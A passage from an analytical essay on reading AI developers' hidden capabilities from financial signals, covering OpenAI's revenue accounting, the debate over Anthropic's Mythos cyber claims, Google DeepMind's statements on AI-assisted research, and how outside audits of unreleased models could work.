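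The main explanation is accounting. When a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Claude, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that the $70 billion figure was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's method. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The choice depends on which company controls the sale and is responsible for delivering the product. Two companies with the same business can reach different answers, according to the accounting professor Francine McKenna, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026).

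However, the accounting difference may not explain the whole gap. A source told Axios that Anthropic's revenue would fall by only about 6–10% if it switched to OpenAI's method. If partners took a similar cut of OpenAI's sales, grossing up $50 billion would add $3–6 billion, well short of $20 billion. But OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft is different, because Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers and OpenAI stopped receiving a share of that revenue around April, according to *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026). Adding all of those sales could fill much of the gap, but would include money OpenAI never gets.

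Another possible cause is a simple mistake. Dina cites a report that the $70 billion came from one investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that run-rate revenue had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. The latest public figure at the time was just over $40 billion for mid-August. An investor who added 70% to that would have got about $70 billion, but counted the growth in July and early August twice.

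OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, or $26.8 billion at a yearly rate, helps to check this. Growth of 70% to $50 billion implies a run rate of $29 billion at the end of June, which fits a company that was growing during the quarter. Growth of 70% to $70 billion implies $41 billion, which doesn't fit nearly as well.

Nobody has settled who was responsible. Dina reports that the Financial Times blamed OpenAI's investors and that CNN's source said the number did not come from OpenAI. But Reuters reported, in a story KSL carried as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, that OpenAI itself had indicated the higher figure to investors at a separate event. The figure could have been an honest comparison, a flattering selection or an error that OpenAI did not rush to correct.

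The mistake would have spoiled a test for hidden capability. In early December, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which is 18 times revenue of $70 billion but 25 times revenue of $50 billion. Anthropic's public offering valued it at about 22 times revenue. An outsider using the $70 billion figure would have thought investors were cautious about OpenAI, while one using $50 billion might have wondered what unreleased work investors had seen.

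### Can a warning sell?

An AI company's warning about its own model can also advertise it, because a model has to be powerful to be dangerous. This makes the warning less clearly an admission against the company's interest than it would be for most products, whose advertising plays down their dangers. Banks that hear a model could break into their systems might want to use it for their own defense. The warning also attracts the press, and it may encourage rules that a large company can afford to follow more easily than a small one.

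Warnings can also harm a company by frightening customers, inviting investigations and letting a rival present itself as the safer choice. Anthropic's leaders have warned about AI for years, including when they had little to sell, so a sales motive can't fully explain their warnings.

One way to judge a company's warning is by what the company gives up when it issues it. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave up general sales and offered selected organisations up to $100 million in free use, which makes its warning more convincing than a paragraph about extinction in a prospectus. But Anthropic was so short of computers that it soon made its urgent deal with SpaceX, and it may not have been able to serve Mythos to everyone anyway. If so, it gave up fewer sales by holding the model back than it seemed to.

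### Was the danger of Mythos marketing?

Many people suspected that Anthropic was hyping Mythos. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes an expert who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that it wasn't clear what part humans had played in finding the flaws. The expert thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden". Wiblin was 50/50 on the question in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, though he had made an alarmed video about the model days after its announcement.

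By June there was enough public evidence for a proper review. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw in software from building an exploit, an attack that uses a known flaw. Anthropic had claimed both abilities together.

The claim about exploits held up. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so the lead is real but its size is uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend.

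Part of the earlier disagreement arose because people tested different versions of Mythos Preview. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version, and those two were close, but the version Anthropic gave to partners in April was much stronger. Several of the first benchmarks were also so easy for both models that they couldn't reveal a gap.

It is less clear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a lot of searching at the time, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos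 found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's main advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms overall and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

Only some of the benchmark scores came from AI developers. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. In one simulation, the April version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

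Critics who alleged hype were mostly wrong about exploits but may have been right about discovery. None of this evidence was available when the March leak moved security companies' shares. Investors had only Anthropic's own description of the model, which proved fairly accurate.

### Reasons to sound weaker

Companies also have reasons to understate what their models can do. A developer that reveals a new ability shows rivals what to aim for and may attract regulators who want to delay the launch.

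Safety commitments can have the same effect. Several developers have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability threshold. If the company itself decides whether the model has reached it, a low assessment saves money and time, so the commitment may make the company less frank about the model's capabilities, contrary to its purpose.

US law limits publicity before a share offering. A company generally can't offer shares to the public before it files a registration statement, and the SEC may treat enthusiastic publicity as an illegal offer, a violation known as gun-jumping. In 2004 Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's offering, and Google had to add the whole interview to its prospectus. It also warned that it might have to buy shares back from investors. A company may still advertise to customers as usual, so Anthropic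 could launch models in June and November 2026. But its executives had good reason to avoid grand predictions for most of that time, so their restraint is weak evidence that they had none to make.

A prospectus also has to appeal to cautious fund managers. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used its S-1 to play down both the danger and how much it was willing to give up for safety. The training delay it announced soon after the share sale fits that reading.

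### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google DeepMind's comments on its Gemini 4 models show how much wording can matter. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant speed-up from using AI. In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told a newspaper that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI, was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

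Both statements can be true. Imagine that Google's internal capability index rises by 10 points a year. Two years ago, human researchers produced nearly all of that gain. Today the easy improvements are gone, so the same researchers produce only 6 points and AI tools supply the other 4. AI is then a major factor in the progress, but the pace hasn't changed.

Kavukcuoglu was also using the term broadly. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), it covers AI that helps researchers design models, adjust settings, generate training data and fix bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself, which is compatible with Decrypt's October report that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of Google's code changes.

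Google earlier attributed Argon's strong score to more computing and organisational investment. That explanation is harder to reconcile with Kavukcuoglu's account, in which AI's help was a major reason for both better quality and faster launches. Kavukcuoglu may have been describing all four Gemini 4 models, which Google released between October 13 and November 18, rather than just Argon, the first of them. AI could also have helped Google launch models more often without making each one a bigger advance.

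The audiences also differed. Google's safety framework treats a large AI-driven speed-up in research as a reason for stronger precautions, so the company had an incentive not to find one in a safety report. Its chief had an incentive to make the lab sound ahead in a newspaper interview.

On balance, the statements don't contradict each other, but readers would form different ideas of how close Google was to AI that builds AI depending on which one they read. The October statement deserves more weight because it reports a measured rate of progress, even though Google designed the index. "A major factor" could mean almost anything from a tenth of the gain to most of it.

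### What happens once people are watching

Alchian had the advantage that nobody was guarding against his method. If governments and rivals openly began to treat certain financial signals as evidence of hidden models, developers would manage those signals. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops working well once people use it as a target.

People and companies have already withheld information from markets in small ways. The Manifold bettors who knew about the AI statement agreed to keep its price down. SpaceX argued successfully that it didn't have to file its contract with Anthropic, and Anthropic blacked out the price of its chips. A developer that wanted more privacy could split a large order among several suppliers, choose ones without public shareholders, or lease computers instead of buying them.

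Hiding a large computer order is usually much cheaper than faking one. A developer with a secret model can disguise a $15 billion order with some legal work and inconvenience, while a developer without one would have to commit to spending $15 billion to create the same impression. It could recover part of the money by renting out the spare computers, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1, but the bluff would still be expensive. A visible order is therefore better evidence that a developer has a secret model than the lack of one is evidence that it doesn't.

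If investors started to treat a warning such as "may imminently meet" as a sign of a breakthrough, lawyers at other companies could put it in every prospectus, and within a year the phrase would no longer indicate one.

The table ranks the main signals from easiest to hardest to fake. The order is a rough judgement, especially in the middle.

| Signal | What faking it would take | How a company could hide the real thing |
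|---|---|---|
| Boast, or a figure from an unnamed source | A conversation | Keep quiet |
| Warning in a prospectus | A sentence, with little legal risk from a false alarm | Use vague wording, at some legal risk |
| Price in a thin prediction or secondary market | Thousands of dollars, or a few million | Forbid staff to trade |
| Funding-round valuation | A friendly investor or generous terms | Put off raising money |
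| Capital-expenditure forecast | Little at first, billions if the company follows through | Lease computers instead |
| Audited revenue or costs | Fraud that the auditor misses | Report only large totals |
| Binding computing contract | Billions, less any income from spare capacity | Use several suppliers, or ones with no public accounts |
| Share price of a huge company, or Treasury yields | More than a developer could afford for long | Usually nothing, since the secret rarely shows |
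| Proof or test result that outsiders can check | The capability itself | Don't publish it |

A signal that is hard to fake can still be useless. Hardly anybody could fake a move in Treasury yields, but outsiders can learn almost nothing from yields about one company's secret model. Audited accounts are a reliable source for revenue but describe research only vaguely. Only the signal in the last row measures capability directly, and the company decides what outsiders see of it.

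### What an outside audit could add

Financial auditors check whether a company received the revenue it reports, but not whether its best unreleased model can do what its executives claim. An outside audit of models could check this, and the disclosure theories suggest what it should report.

The simplest useful fact for an auditor to confirm every quarter is whether a developer has finished training a model stronger than its public ones. Investors could then distinguish a company with an impressive secret from one still waiting for results, which would remove the reason Dye gives for companies to stay silent.

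Verrecchia's reason for withholding information is harder to remove, because rivals can read an audit too. An auditor could limit the damage by publishing a broad result, such as whether the hidden model is more than six months ahead of the public trend in hacking, without explaining how the developer achieved it. Rivals would still learn that such a lead is possible. Some results may be safe to share only with a government.

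An auditor could also check the definitions behind the figures a company promotes most. Visiting the workers who typed in Presto's orders would have been enough to discredit its 95% figure, and checking Nate's dashboard would apparently have been enough to discredit Nate's. The auditor could also publish OpenAI's gross and net revenue side by side, with the date each figure refers to.

The main weakness is that a company could choose what to show. An auditor who had tested only the early version of Mythos Preview would have correctly reported that it was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. For an audit to be reliable, auditors would need a complete list of the developer's trained models, the dates staff began using them, and the freedom to choose which ones to test. They would also need enough time and computing power to find out what a model can do, since a weak test can make a strong model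 look ordinary. If the developer pays the auditor and can replace it, the auditor also has a reason to be lenient.
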